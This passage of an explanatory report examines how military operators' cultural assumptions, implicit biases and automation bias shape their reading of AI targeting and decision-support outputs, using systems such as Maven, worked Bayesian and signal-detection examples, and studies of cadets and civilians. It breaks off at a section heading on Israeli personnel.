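# Cultural and Unconscious Bias in Military Operators Who Interpret AI Outputs

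## What is an AI decision-support system, and where can its user's bias enter?

An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and offers a classification, ranking or recommendation, which a person may accept or reject. Armed forces use such systems to find vehicles in satellite images, summarise intelligence and prioritise possible targets. The operator is the person who reads the output and then acts on it, passes it on or approves it, whether a junior analyst or a general who approves a strike. Operators already have habits of trusting or distrusting machines. They also hold beliefs about other people, some of which they have never examined. Most experiments measure either trust in machines or prejudice about people, but both affect the same judgement when an operator interprets an output.

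Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, find no single clean definition of an AI decision-support system in the literature and instead describe six functions: taking in many kinds of data, generating information suited to a particular user, letting users build their own displays, automating some of the steps that carry out a decision, sharing data with other users, and connecting to older military systems. Most of these functions don't look like advice, but they still matter for bias, since an operator who lays out a display also decides what to leave off it.

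The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, a targeting and intelligence platform that Palantir supplies to the US military. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes two Pentagon officials. One said the system had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September, and the other credited it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran. Both officials favour the programme, and the number of strikes does not show how often people reviewed the software's advice and rejected it.

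### One detection, from satellite to commander

Two accounts let us follow a single output through Maven. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) is a study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which shaped the system through a series of exercises. *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* is a first-hand description written around mid-2023 by Chabrier-Montijo, a targeting officer in the same corps.

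The process starts when a satellite takes an optical or radar image of a place that somebody has already chosen to look at. The staff mark out "named areas of interest", using earlier detections to help draw the next ones. An officer who knows the district can add a place that nobody was watching, but one who has decided that a valley is hostile can keep the satellites on it and then read the many detections there as proof, when they partly reflect the number of images taken.

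Next, a computer-vision model searches the image for the kinds of object it can recognise, including missile launchers, towed guns, radars and ships. The operator has less influence here, though Maven's users can choose which algorithm to run and can notice when one stops working well. Soldiers told Probasco about an algorithm that performed worse when the weather changed; they reported the problem to the developers, who improved it. People can easily forget that the model has a limited list of classes. It may label an odd piece of farm machinery as a gun because that is the nearest match on the list.

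The system marks its results on the operator's screen. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* describes yellow boxes around potential targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones. Unless the display also gives a score, a yellow box looks the same whether the model's confidence was very high or only just over the threshold. Even when there is a score, a label scored 0.9 isn't necessarily right nine times in ten; somebody has to check that against real outcomes. Wording also matters. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) compares a display that reads "there is a 90% chance of an uprising" with one stating that unrest followed within some weeks in 90% of the cases where certain indicators appeared. Both give the same number, but someone who reads the longer version can ask whether the town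 in question is like the towns in those cases.

Then an analyst accepts or rejects the detection. The analyst can add important context, such as that the launcher is real but has been rusting in that yard for ten years, but can also pass on the word "launcher" without the doubt that came with it. Chabrier-Montijo explains that the analysts' decisions are used to improve the model, so a mistake that analysts make consistently could become one that the model makes too.

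Operators also have little time. Probasco reports that Army leaders hope units will make 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to choose or dismiss a target. That is one decision every 3.6 seconds, or one every 72 seconds per person if the roughly 20 people in the corps's targeting cell share the work evenly. She writes that the cell has matched the performance of one from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. This is a remarkable gain in efficiency, but the comparison doesn't measure error, and some of the larger staff were presumably in a position to object to a targeting decision.

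Detections that analysts confirm go to vetting. Staff compare each one with a list of the most valuable kinds of target, standards for selecting targets, and a table of guidance on how to attack them, all of which the commander approved earlier. The commander's assumptions therefore enter twice, first in these criteria and again when the commander approves a target. By then, the commander is several steps removed from the original image and is judging a nomination that a model flagged and an analyst confirmed. If the analyst merely clicked "accept" on a yellow box, the nomination rests on the model's detection alone, even though it can look like two independent findings.

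The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) distinguishes decision-support systems from autonomous weapons in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, which grew out of an expert workshop in 2025. Once somebody activates an autonomous weapon, it identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention, so a false identification can kill directly. A wrong output from a decision-support system causes harm only if a person acts on it. People still shape what an autonomous weapon does by deciding what it may attack and where, but nobody interprets the individual result. Some equipment can work either way. For example, the American air-defence systems Patriot and Aegis can fire at incoming missiles automatically if their operators switch them into that mode.

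Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, thinks that relying on a person to catch a decision-support system's errors gives a false sense of security. She points out that the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, because the flight computer handles the launch better and manual corrections make a crash more likely. Whether a person improves on an output depends on what information they have that the machine lacks, and on what they wrongly believe.

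### Types of system now in use

Armed forces now use several main types of AI decision-support system, which vendors often combine in one product. Target recognition systems find and label objects in imagery, as the Broad Area Surveillance–Targeting component of Maven does in Chabrier-Montijo's account. Target nomination systems propose whom or what to attack, and Israel's Lavender reportedly does this with people. Data fusion systems combine separate feeds into one picture, as the Maven Smart System as a whole does with more than 150 sources, according to Palantir's demonstrations.

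Finally, chatbots answer questions and draft text. The Pentagon offers its staff several through the GenAI.mil platform, which had more than two million users in one week, according to an official cited in Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* describes tools that are cleared for sensitive but unclassified information and meant for paperwork-heavy jobs such as planning, policy and logistics. Chatbots also overlap with targeting systems. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) describes users asking Maven questions in ordinary language, at that time through Anthropic's model Claude, under an arrangement that was about to end.

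Some of these outputs are easier to check than others. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, points out that people can, at least in principle, verify whether a vehicle was a launcher and retrain the model if it wasn't. They can't check a generated plan or a forecast of the enemy's intentions this way at the time, and they may still disagree about it afterwards, since a plan that failed may have been the best one available. Pfaff expects machines to take over more of the sorting and detecting while soldiers concentrate on interpreting the results. If he is right, people will be left with the work in which their mistaken assumptions take longest to correct.

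### Six terms at one checkpoint

An invented scene helps distinguish the different errors. At dusk, outside a farming town, a sergeant watches the output of a model that checks camera footage of approaching vehicles for weapons. A white pickup comes up the road. The driver is a young man who keeps his eyes down. Irrigation pipes lie under a blanket in the back, but the sergeant can see only a long shape. The screen reads "possible weapon, 0.6". In trials, six in ten vehicles with this score carried a weapon. The sergeant can wave the truck through, order a search, or report an armed man to the platoon leader, who may give the order to fire.

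Calibrated reliance means following advice when it is likely to be right and rejecting it when it is likely to be wrong. If the chance of weapons is six in ten and the sergeant has no other information, searching the truck is sensible. The search finds pipes, but the sergeant has not made a mistake, because the same policy finds the weapons in the other trucks.

Automation bias is relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants, and Kahn adds that people do this even when other evidence contradicts the advice. Suppose the blanket slips and a second camera clearly shows the ends of the pipes, but the sergeant still reports an armed man because of the label. Acting on wrong advice in this way is a commission error. An omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no alert, as when the next car has no label and the sergeant waves it on without noticing the rifle on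 the back seat.

In algorithm aversion, the sergeant rejects the system's advice even though it is accurate enough to follow. That morning the system flagged a load of shovels, and the whole post laughed about it. Since then, the sergeant has let flagged trucks through without a search. This saves the farmer with his pipes a delay, but it also lets the man behind him through with a machine gun.

Unconscious bias, or implicit bias, is an association with a social group that affects a person's judgement without their intending it. Suppose two pickups arrive with the same label from the AI system and the same sort of blanket. The first driver belongs to the ethnic group from which most of the insurgents come, and the second doesn't. The sergeant reports the first driver as a gunman but orders a search of the second driver's truck, and would sincerely deny that ethnicity affected either decision.

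A cultural assumption is a belief about what behaviour, dress or speech means that members of a group share and seldom question. Where the sergeant grew up, people assume that a man who won't look at you is hiding something, but in this town a young man lowers his eyes before an official out of respect. The sergeant writes "evasive" in the report, and the platoon leader now has two warning signs instead of one. The sergeant would readily state this belief, which isn't possible with an unconscious bias, and anyone from the town could quickly correct it.

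Confirmation bias is seeking or weighing evidence so that it supports what one already believes. Because the morning briefing included a warning about a white pickup, the sergeant zooms in on the blanket and never checks the number plate, which would have shown that this truck passes every evening. The sergeant takes the system's score of 0.6 as proof, but would have blamed a score of 0.2 on a dirty lens.

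Several of these errors produce the same false report, that a man carrying pipes was armed. They need different remedies, though, and those remedies can work against each other. Telling the sergeant to trust the system less may reduce automation bias, but the sergeant then has to rely more on personal judgement, including any assumptions about lowered eyes and ethnic groups.

### Where bias in military AI comes from

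Governments that discuss bias in military AI have mostly worried about the software. In the SIPRI background paper *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, Blanchard and Bruun (2024) name three sources of bias: society, data processing and algorithm development, and use. Some engineers use "bias" neutrally for any inclination in a system, so they would say that a weapon that looks for one type of enemy tank has a bias towards that tank. The states in this debate use the word more narrowly, to mean that a system treats some groups of people unfairly.

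Bias in society gets into a system mainly through its data, even when the data are accurate. If security forces have watched one district more closely than others for years, an accurate record of past targets will over-represent that district. The people who label the data and build the model can also introduce bias through their choices. They often need a proxy for something they can't measure directly, and the system can become biased if they use age or sex as a proxy for being a fighter. SIPRI's later report gives the example of a system whose training data presented groups of armed young men as enemy behaviour. Such a system could mistake men who are hunting, or firing into the air at a celebration, for fighters.

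Bias in use is a broad category that covers bias arising after deployment. Blanchard and Bruun include models trained on rural scenes that work badly in a city, and systems that adapt to their users' preferences. The later report adds gradual changes during a long war, when more people live with disabilities and civilians move about differently than they did when the developers collected the data. The operator's own bias is one part of this category. For example, Blanchard and Bruun mention automation bias, which can lead people to treat an output as objective and act on it.

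Society and development both shape that part. The sergeant also grew up in a society and learned there who looks dangerous. If the developers use youth and maleness as proxies for being a fighter, the screen will keep showing the sergeant young men. Probasco and colleagues tell commanders to be especially wary of this combination, because a skew in the system may grow when it matches its users' personal or cultural biases. They take the warning from an earlier report for the Red Cross and did not measure the effect themselves. The effect is plausible, however, because an operator will probably look again at a surprising output but may not recheck an expected one.

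## How can a biased reader turn an even-handed output into an unequal decision?

An operator can strike one group of people and spare another even when a detector makes the same mistakes at the same rates on both. This can happen if the operator starts from a wrong belief about one group, counts a clue that the model has already counted, or checks one group's flags less carefully. The worked examples use invented groups and numbers to keep the arithmetic easy.

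### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief. To work out how likely it is that a flagged person is hostile, you need to know how common hostile people are, how often the detector flags them, and how often it flags everyone else:

P(hostile | flag) = P(flag | hostile) × P(hostile) ÷ P(flag)

The bar means "given", and P(flag) is the share of all people whom the detector flags, rightly or wrongly.

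The rule is often easier to use with odds. Odds of 1 to 9 mean one hostile person for every nine harmless ones, or 10%. To update the odds, you multiply them by the strength of the evidence, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × [P(flag | hostile) ÷ P(flag | harmless)]

If a detector flags 90% of hostile people and 10% of harmless ones, a flag multiplies the odds that a person is hostile by nine, whatever those odds were before.

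### A wrong starting belief

Two groups each have 1,000 people, of whom 100 are hostile. In each group, the detector flags 90 of the hostile people and 90 of the 900 harmless ones, so a flagged person from either group has a 50% chance of being hostile.

The operator, however, assumes that 30% of one group are hostile. If that were true, the detector would flag 270 of 300 hostile people and 70 of 700 harmless ones, so about 79% of the people flagged (270 of 340) would be hostile. If the rules allow a strike when the probability that someone is hostile is at least 70%, the operator strikes everyone flagged in this group and nobody in the other. The strikes hit 90 harmless people in one group and none in the other, although the detector raised 90 false alarms in each. Half of the strikes were mistakes, while the operator expected about one in five to be.

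A smaller error in the operator's belief would have the same effect, because any assumed share of threats above about 21% puts the chance that a flagged person is a threat past the 70% threshold. A better detector would make the error matter less. If it flagged only 1% of harmless people, that chance would be 91% at the true rate and 97% at the assumed one, and the operator would treat both groups alike.

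Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, model a person who overestimates the gap between two groups and work out when a machine's output can correct that belief. If the machine gives one pooled prediction for both groups, the person can revise the overall level but learns nothing about the gap. Separate predictions for each group do narrow the believed gap. In the simplest case, the new estimate is a weighted average of the gap the person believed in and the true one. The true gap gets more weight as the data grow, unless the person was already certain, in which case the belief doesn't change. For example, if a person believes in a 20-point gap that doesn't exist, and their uncertainty about each group's average is as large as the variation between individuals, nine observations per group reduce the believed gap to 2 points.

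Hiding group membership from a system makes it fair if the machine decides alone, but does not change what a biased reader believes. For the imaginary detector, the useful correction would be to tell the operator that flags have been right half the time in each group.

Gillis and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 1,241 people recruited online guessed how others had scored on a maths test. Participants saw each test-taker's age, sex and education, along with the average score of similar people, which stood in for the algorithm. When that average combined men and women, participants rated women lower overall, although the women had done better. When participants saw separate averages for men and women, the difference in ratings disappeared. These results are preliminary and only partly consistent with prejudice. When men and women had the same age and education, participants rated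 them similarly with the combined average and rated women higher with separate averages. Participants seem to have misjudged how age and education relate to women's scores, rather than rating women lower because of their sex.

### Counting the same clue twice

In this example, the odds that a person is hostile start at 1 to 9, and each of two clues triples them. If the clues are independent, meaning that having one makes the other no more likely among hostile people or among harmless people, the odds become 9 to 9, or 50%. The model has used both clues, that the person is a young man and that he drove at night along a road that fighters use, so the screen shows 50%. The operator then sees in the picture that the person is a young man and triples the odds again. They are now 3 to 1, or 75%, which puts the person over the threshold.

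An older woman also scores 50%, because she drove along the same road and called a suspect's phone. The operator sees nothing in her picture to raise that estimate, so she stays at 50% and lives. The operator may be right that young men are more often hostile, an assumption that armed forces have built into the category of the "military-age male". But the model's score already accounts for age and sex, so an operator who adjusts for them again counts them twice. This is easy to do if the screen doesn't list what went into the score.

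Skilled professionals do make errors of this kind. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimate of the probability of disease. The AI had looked at the same X-ray as the radiologist, so their opinions overlapped, but the radiologists combined them as if they were independent. The researchers described each radiologist's conclusion with a formula that can be put roughly like this:

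final log-odds = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds from one's own reading)

An ideal reader sets both b and d to 1 and counts only the part of the AI's evidence that goes beyond their own reading. Automation bias means that b is larger than d. The radiologists instead gave the AI too little weight, and they also failed to allow for the overlap between its evidence and their own. In the model, a reader who fully trusts their own evidence and only underweights the AI never makes worse decisions because of its advice, but a reader who ignores the overlap sometimes does. The study shows that experts double count evidence in an image, but its participants were civilians reading lung images, so it doesn't establish whether soldiers double count age or ethnicity.

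Showing the operator which clues the model used may help. However, *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) proves that when clues are correlated, highlighting more of them to what it calls a naive reader does not necessarily improve the decision, and the best display sometimes leaves one out. A line reading "male, aged 18 to 25" might stop an operator from counting youth again, or it might prompt the operator to do so.

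### Checking one group less carefully

An operator with accurate beliefs and no double counting can still produce unequal results. Suppose each group has 100 flags, 50 of them wrong. An operator who catches and discards 60% of the errors in one group but 30% in the other will approve 20 wrong flags in the first group and 35 in the second.

Each wrong approval looks like an ordinary oversight. The reviewer may speak the first group's language, or may have grown up in similar villages and know what an irrigation pump looks like. Or the reviewer may open the second camera feed only when a flag is surprising. That would be a form of selective adherence, which means following machine advice when it matches one's stereotype and discounting it when it doesn't.

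The difference then gets into the records. If the reviewer approves all the correct flags, the file will list 70 confirmed threats in one group and 85 in the other, although the true number is 50 in each. A planner who trusts the file will conclude that the second group is about a fifth more dangerous, and the next operator may start from that belief. If the model also learns from these decisions, as Maven's does, the detector may become biased too. Comparing approval rates isn't enough to show that the reviewer is biased, because a good reviewer would also approve 70% and 85% of the flags if the second group really had more threats. Checking for bias requires finding out who the approved people were.

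### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well a person can tell two things apart and how much evidence they want before acting. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) applies the theory to alarms and the people who respond to them.

Imagine placing everyone on a line according to how suspicious they look. Harmless people form one bell curve and hostile people form another, further to the right, and the curves overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The threshold is the point on the line beyond which the operator decides that someone is hostile. Moving the threshold to the left catches more hostile people and hits more harmless ones, but doesn't make the operator any better at telling them apart. You can calculate sensitivity from two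 percentages:

d′ = z(share of hostile people flagged) − z(share of harmless people flagged)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. The imaginary detector, with its rates of 90% and 10%, has a d′ of about 2.6.

The best threshold depends on how common hostile people are and on the cost of each kind of mistake. The likelihood ratio that an operator should demand before acting is:

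β* = [P(harmless) ÷ P(hostile)] × [cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss]

The first bracket is 9 if 10% of people are hostile and about 2.3 if 30% are. The operator with the wrong starting belief therefore requires only about a quarter as much evidence against one group as against the other.

The second bracket allows for a bias in how much an operator cares about deaths in different groups, even when the operator estimates danger correctly. A 70% strike threshold implies that hitting a harmless person is about 2.3 times as bad as letting a hostile one go. An operator who cares less about deaths in one group might act as if hitting a harmless member of that group were only two-thirds as bad as letting a hostile one go, which lowers the threshold for that group to 40%. If every flag means a 50% chance that the person is hostile, this operator can read every flag correctly and still strike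 only that group, so better statistics would not help.

Bias can reduce sensitivity too. An operator who never learned how people in a district dress, greet each other or carry tools will find its farmers and fighters harder to tell apart. From the wrong approvals alone, you can't tell whether this has happened or whether the threshold has moved. Suppose the reviewer of flags also discards some real threats:

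| Reviewer's behaviour | Real threats approved | False flags approved | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the first group | 90% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Towards the second group, if sensitivity is lower | 90% | 70% | 0.8 |
| Towards the second group, if the threshold is lower | 98% | 70% | 1.5 |

The second group suffers the same number of wrongful approvals whether the reviewer can't read the scene or can read it but is quicker to approve. A local adviser or a closer camera might help in the first case, but more footage will probably make little difference in the second. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) applies the same analysis to both the person and the machine, giving each its own sensitivity and threshold in a weapon system's choice between engaging and aborting.

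### Misreading the percentage

An operator may also misread the number on the screen. In *59 Percent Likely Hostile*, published by War on the Rocks, the pilot Daniel Eichler and the data engineer Ronald Thompson imagine a soldier whose drone finds three men a kilometre away. The tablet gives a 59% chance that they are hostile, based on their location, activity and appearance, and offers a closer look, a handover to a larger drone, or a strike. One soldier may treat 59% as a coin toss, while another may treat it as a certainty. The article is an opinion piece without data, but the worry is reasonable. Eichler and Thompson point to the American election of 2016, when many people took a 30% chance of a Trump victory to mean that he couldn't win, although a cancer patient with a 30% chance of survival might feel hopeful. If an operator rounds 59% up for one group of people and down for another,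 the same number will lead to different decisions.

Their advice also shows how easily the soldier could count the same evidence twice. They suggest that the soldier might use local knowledge, for example that fighters in the area wear a particular style of clothing. This helps if the model didn't take the clothing into account, but the 59% already reflects the men's appearance.

Another common mistake, which psychologists call the inverse fallacy, is to confuse the chance that a hostile person is flagged with the chance that a flagged person is hostile. An operator who hears that the detector "catches 90% of hostile people" may conclude that a flagged person is 90% likely to be hostile. In the imaginary groups, the actual chance is 50%, and in a group where only 1% are hostile, it is about 8%. An operator who assumes 90% for everyone is therefore most unfair to the most peaceful group.

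In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, Mandel (2015) tested 43 trainees at the Canadian Forces School of Military Intelligence on puzzles of this type. No AI was involved. The trainees learned how common an attribute was in groups A and B, and whether a mystery person had it. They then estimated the chance that the person belonged to each group. The two estimates should add up to 100%, but on average they came to 91%. About half of the trainees at least once chose the group they had just rated less likely.

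Mandel then gave a short lesson in drawing trees of whole numbers (natural frequencies), like the counts of 1,000 people above. Afterwards the estimates added up to 99%, and 83% of the trainees always chose the group they had rated more likely. The study had no comparison group, and the second test came straight after the lesson. Every puzzle put half the population in each group, so the puzzles didn't test whether trainees overlook a low base rate.

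Other studies make the improvement more believable. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* reports that before training in natural frequencies, 21% of 160 gynaecologists could work out the chance of breast cancer after a positive mammogram, and 87% could after training. The benefit also seems to last. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* describes an experiment in which people who learned the formula fell from about 60% correct to 20% within five weeks, while those who learned to draw frequency grids or trees stayed accurate. But even a perfect tree doesn't fix the operator's starting estimate, so an operator who believes that 30% of a group are hostile can still arrive at 79%.

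### Can a human check only improve on the machine?

A human check can reduce errors for everyone and still create an inequality. Where the reviewer could only discard flags, wrongful approvals fell from 50 to 20 in one group and from 50 to 35 in the other. People in both groups were safer from mistaken strikes than they would have been without the review, so removing the reviewer would be a poor way to restore equality.

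The argument fails when a person can turn a doubtful output into a strike. In the example of the wrong starting belief, a program that applied the 70% rule would have struck nobody, since each flagged person had only a 50% chance of being a threat. The operator struck 180 people, half of them harmless. Even a reviewer who can only discard flags may discard those on real threats, who may later attack soldiers.

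Meyer and Kuchar calculate the most that a person and an alarm can achieve together. If each has a d′ of 1, the best combination has a d′ of about 1.3. With equal numbers of threats and non-threats and equally serious errors, that raises the share of correct decisions from 69% to 74%. If the alarm has a d′ of 2 and the person 1, the combination reaches only 2.06, less than one percentage point better than the alarm alone. These limits assume that the person's information is uncorrelated with the alarm's and that the person weighs the two perfectly. When one is much better than the other, a small error in how much the person trusts the alarm can lower accuracy by more than the best combination could raise it.

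Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists did no better on average with the AI's advice, even though they moved their estimates towards it and the AI was more accurate than 78% of them, judged by agreement with five specialists. The advice helped when the AI predicted with confidence that disease was absent, and did harm when its prediction was uncertain. Access to patients' histories, which the AI did not have, made the radiologists more accurate. But given how they combined the evidence, the best arrangement sent most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who hadn't seen its advice.

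A human check therefore helps when the person knows something relevant that the machine doesn't, accounts for what they both know, and gives the machine's advice roughly the weight it deserves. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) offers a way to test whether the person knows anything extra, by comparing the best decisions possible from the AI's predictions alone with the best possible from those predictions plus the person's own decisions. If the two are equally good, the person's decisions add no useful information.

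The machine's confidence also helps if it is informative. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows, in theory and in an experiment on visual judgments, that people can do better with a less accurate AI if its confidence more clearly separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A reviewer using such a system can tell which flags need more time.

An armed force would have to test all of this separately for each group of people its operators watch. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors in one group and 30% in the other has the same overall score, 45%, as one who catches 45% in both. Similarly, an officer who knows one valley well may improve on the machine's output there, but after transferring to the next valley may overrule the machine just as confidently and make its output worse.

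## Do soldiers trust AI advice too much or too little?

Researchers have run only a few experiments on how soldiers use machine advice, and the results seem to contradict each other. American cadets seldom gave up a correct answer to follow an AI's wrong advice, and Israeli military personnel approved strikes less readily when the intelligence came from a machine than from an officer. But civilians in a simulated drone mission often changed their minds about whom to kill after a computer gave them random advice. The researchers tested different situations and defined too much or too little trust differently.

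### Earlier research on civilians

Much of the early work on automation bias came from aviation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students carry out a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed more of the events it failed to announce than students who had only the instruments. They also sometimes followed the aid's wrong instructions even though the instruments showed otherwise.

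Lyell and Coiera (2016) later reviewed research of this kind. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, quote their finding that people made more of these errors with an aid that was consistently highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. This is probably because people who keep finding an aid right stop thinking it is worth checking, while occasional mistakes give them a reason to keep checking.

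Armed forces still have good reason to want accurate systems, even if users catch a smaller share of their mistakes. Suppose one aid makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 cases and its user accepts 80% of them, or 8. Another aid makes 200 mistakes in 1,000 cases, and its more suspicious user accepts 30% of them, or 60. The more trusting user is still much safer, but would look far worse in a review of only the cases where the aid was wrong.

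Other psychologists found too little trust. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it made fewer than a person did. But Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, argued that people often prefer an algorithm's judgment to a human one. They cite experiments from the 1990s in which people working on logic problems agreed more with an argument from an "expert system" than with the same argument from a human, and kept this preference even after seeing the system err.

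*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Few armed forces would buy a system less accurate than their analysts, so military operators may usually be in the second situation. But the tasks were mostly civilian, so the results don't establish how a soldier would use AI advice about a possible target.

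### Friend or foe: 9,000 civilians and an aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary's. Participants had to judge by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. They practised on five pictures without a time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. In each of the ten test rounds that followed, they had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In the five harder rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden.

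After a participant answered, a "team member" usually offered a second opinion, and the participant could keep the first answer or switch. In rounds without advice, the first answer stood. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right. Participants who received advice switched 23% of the time.

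The main result is the curve in the title. Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1, based on familiarity with the subject, experience using AI or writing code, and a two-question quiz that almost everybody failed. They expected complete novices to distrust the AI, people with a little knowledge to rely on it too much, and experts to rely on it about as much as they should. This would be a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

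Switching after AI advice did rise and then fall. Their model puts it at 20% for people with no AI background, 25% at the peak and 16% at the top of the scale. If B is the background score, the part of the model that produces the curve is:

log-odds of switching = constant + 1.289 × B − 1.547 × B²

The first B term raises switching and the squared term lowers it, so predicted switching peaks at a score of about 0.42. That is well above the average score of 0.23, although the raw data peak closer to the average. The 16% is the equation's prediction for a perfect score of 1, but nobody in the sample scored above about 0.9. At a score of 0.86, the equation predicts roughly 19%. The most knowledgeable people therefore relied on the AI about as often as the novices did.

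That makes the names for the parts of the curve hard to justify from switching rates alone. Horowitz and Kahn call a switching rate of about 20% aversion at one end of the curve and suitable reliance at the other. The rate includes switches to both right and wrong answers, so it measures how much people relied on the advice, but not whether they relied on it too much.

A smaller analysis in the same paper gives better evidence of calibration. Among participants who had done badly during practice, Horowitz and Kahn looked at whether switching corrected a wrong answer or replaced a right one. As AI background increased, the share of switches that corrected a wrong answer rose from around 50% to nearly 70%. This suggests that people who knew more about AI were better at choosing when to follow it, at least if they were weak at the task.

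The participants did little better than chance. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, and random guessing would have averaged 2.5. Horowitz and Kahn defend using civilians by saying there is no reason to expect soldiers to do this task differently, but the next experiment gave some reason to doubt that.

### West Point cadets and young civilians

Kahn and colleagues gave the same aircraft task to cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. The director of a required international relations course emailed 529 cadets, and 236 completed the survey for a very small amount of course credit. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier nine-country survey aged 25 or younger who had attended university.

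In the headline result, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. These figures come from the five easier rounds, in which a careful person could see the right answer. They cover all trials with an AI adviser, including those in which the advice was right and this mistake was impossible. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were 8.3% for cadets, or about one in twelve, and 18.2% for civilians.

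Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and teaching about AI may have helped the cadets do better, though they say they can't prove it. Their data give little support to the AI part of this explanation. If knowing about AI protected the cadets, the better-informed people in the sample should have followed wrong advice less often. But in the model of who followed wrong advice, neither a person's background in AI nor their trust in it made a detectable difference.

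The cadets were also better at recognising the aircraft. They got 77% right in practice, against 52% for the young civilians. Someone who can tell the two aircraft apart has more reason to ignore a wrong second opinion than someone who is guessing. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and the gap remained, but five practice pictures measure skill only roughly, so the adjustment may have missed some of the difference. Motivation might matter too, because the future officers had a professional reason to care about the exercise and the civilians did not.

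The comparison has other weaknesses. The cadets were American and 72% male, while the civilians came from nine countries and were 43% male. The civilian survey took place in 2022, three years before the cadets', and chatbots became familiar to many people in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about new technology. That is true of the first answer, but less obviously true of the decision to trust an AI's correction. Cadets are also not yet officers, and they may be the people most likely to remember recent teaching on automation.

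The study also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, which Kahn and colleagues present as evidence that algorithm aversion is much more common than automation bias. To see what is wrong with these figures, it helps to list the possible cases:

| First answer | AI's advice | If the person keeps the first answer | If the person switches |
|---|---|---|---|
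| Right | Right | They agree with the AI | They abandon a shared right answer |
| Right | Wrong | They resist bad advice | Automation bias |
| Wrong | Right | Possible algorithm aversion | They use good advice |
| Wrong | Wrong | They share the AI's mistake | They correct a shared mistake |

Only people who start with a wrong answer and then receive correct advice can show aversion. Kahn and colleagues say they chose trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but they seem to have included others. They report 516 trials, close to the roughly 524 that should have had AI advice of any kind, given 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and an AI adviser in four of the nine conditions.

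If the advice was right in about half of those trials, cadets had some 258 chances to reject correct advice, and the study counted 229 rejections, almost nine in ten. Cadets who recognised 77% of the aircraft in practice are unlikely to have rejected nearly all the correct advice they got. In most of the trials counted as rejections, the cadet had probably answered correctly, received matching advice from the AI, and kept the answer. We therefore can't tell from the 44.4% how often cadets were averse to AI, or from the similar figure for civilians whether the two groups were equally averse.

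Even without this problem, Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have kept their first answers because they trusted their own judgment, distrusted the AI, or both. They also note that they could not measure omission errors. Participants could not revise their answers when no advice arrived, so the experiment did not test whether people become less vigilant when a system gives no advice.

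More encouragingly, cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5%) as when they described it as still in testing (4.6%), and it mattered little whether the adviser was an AI or a human. The young civilians hardly responded to the description. Cadets were also more likely than the civilians to find AI exciting and more likely to call it dangerous. On balance, they disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the civilians agreed. This looks like the attitude an army would want, provided that systems are labelled honestly. In the experiment, advisers described as extensively tested were wrong as often as those described as still in testing.

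### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

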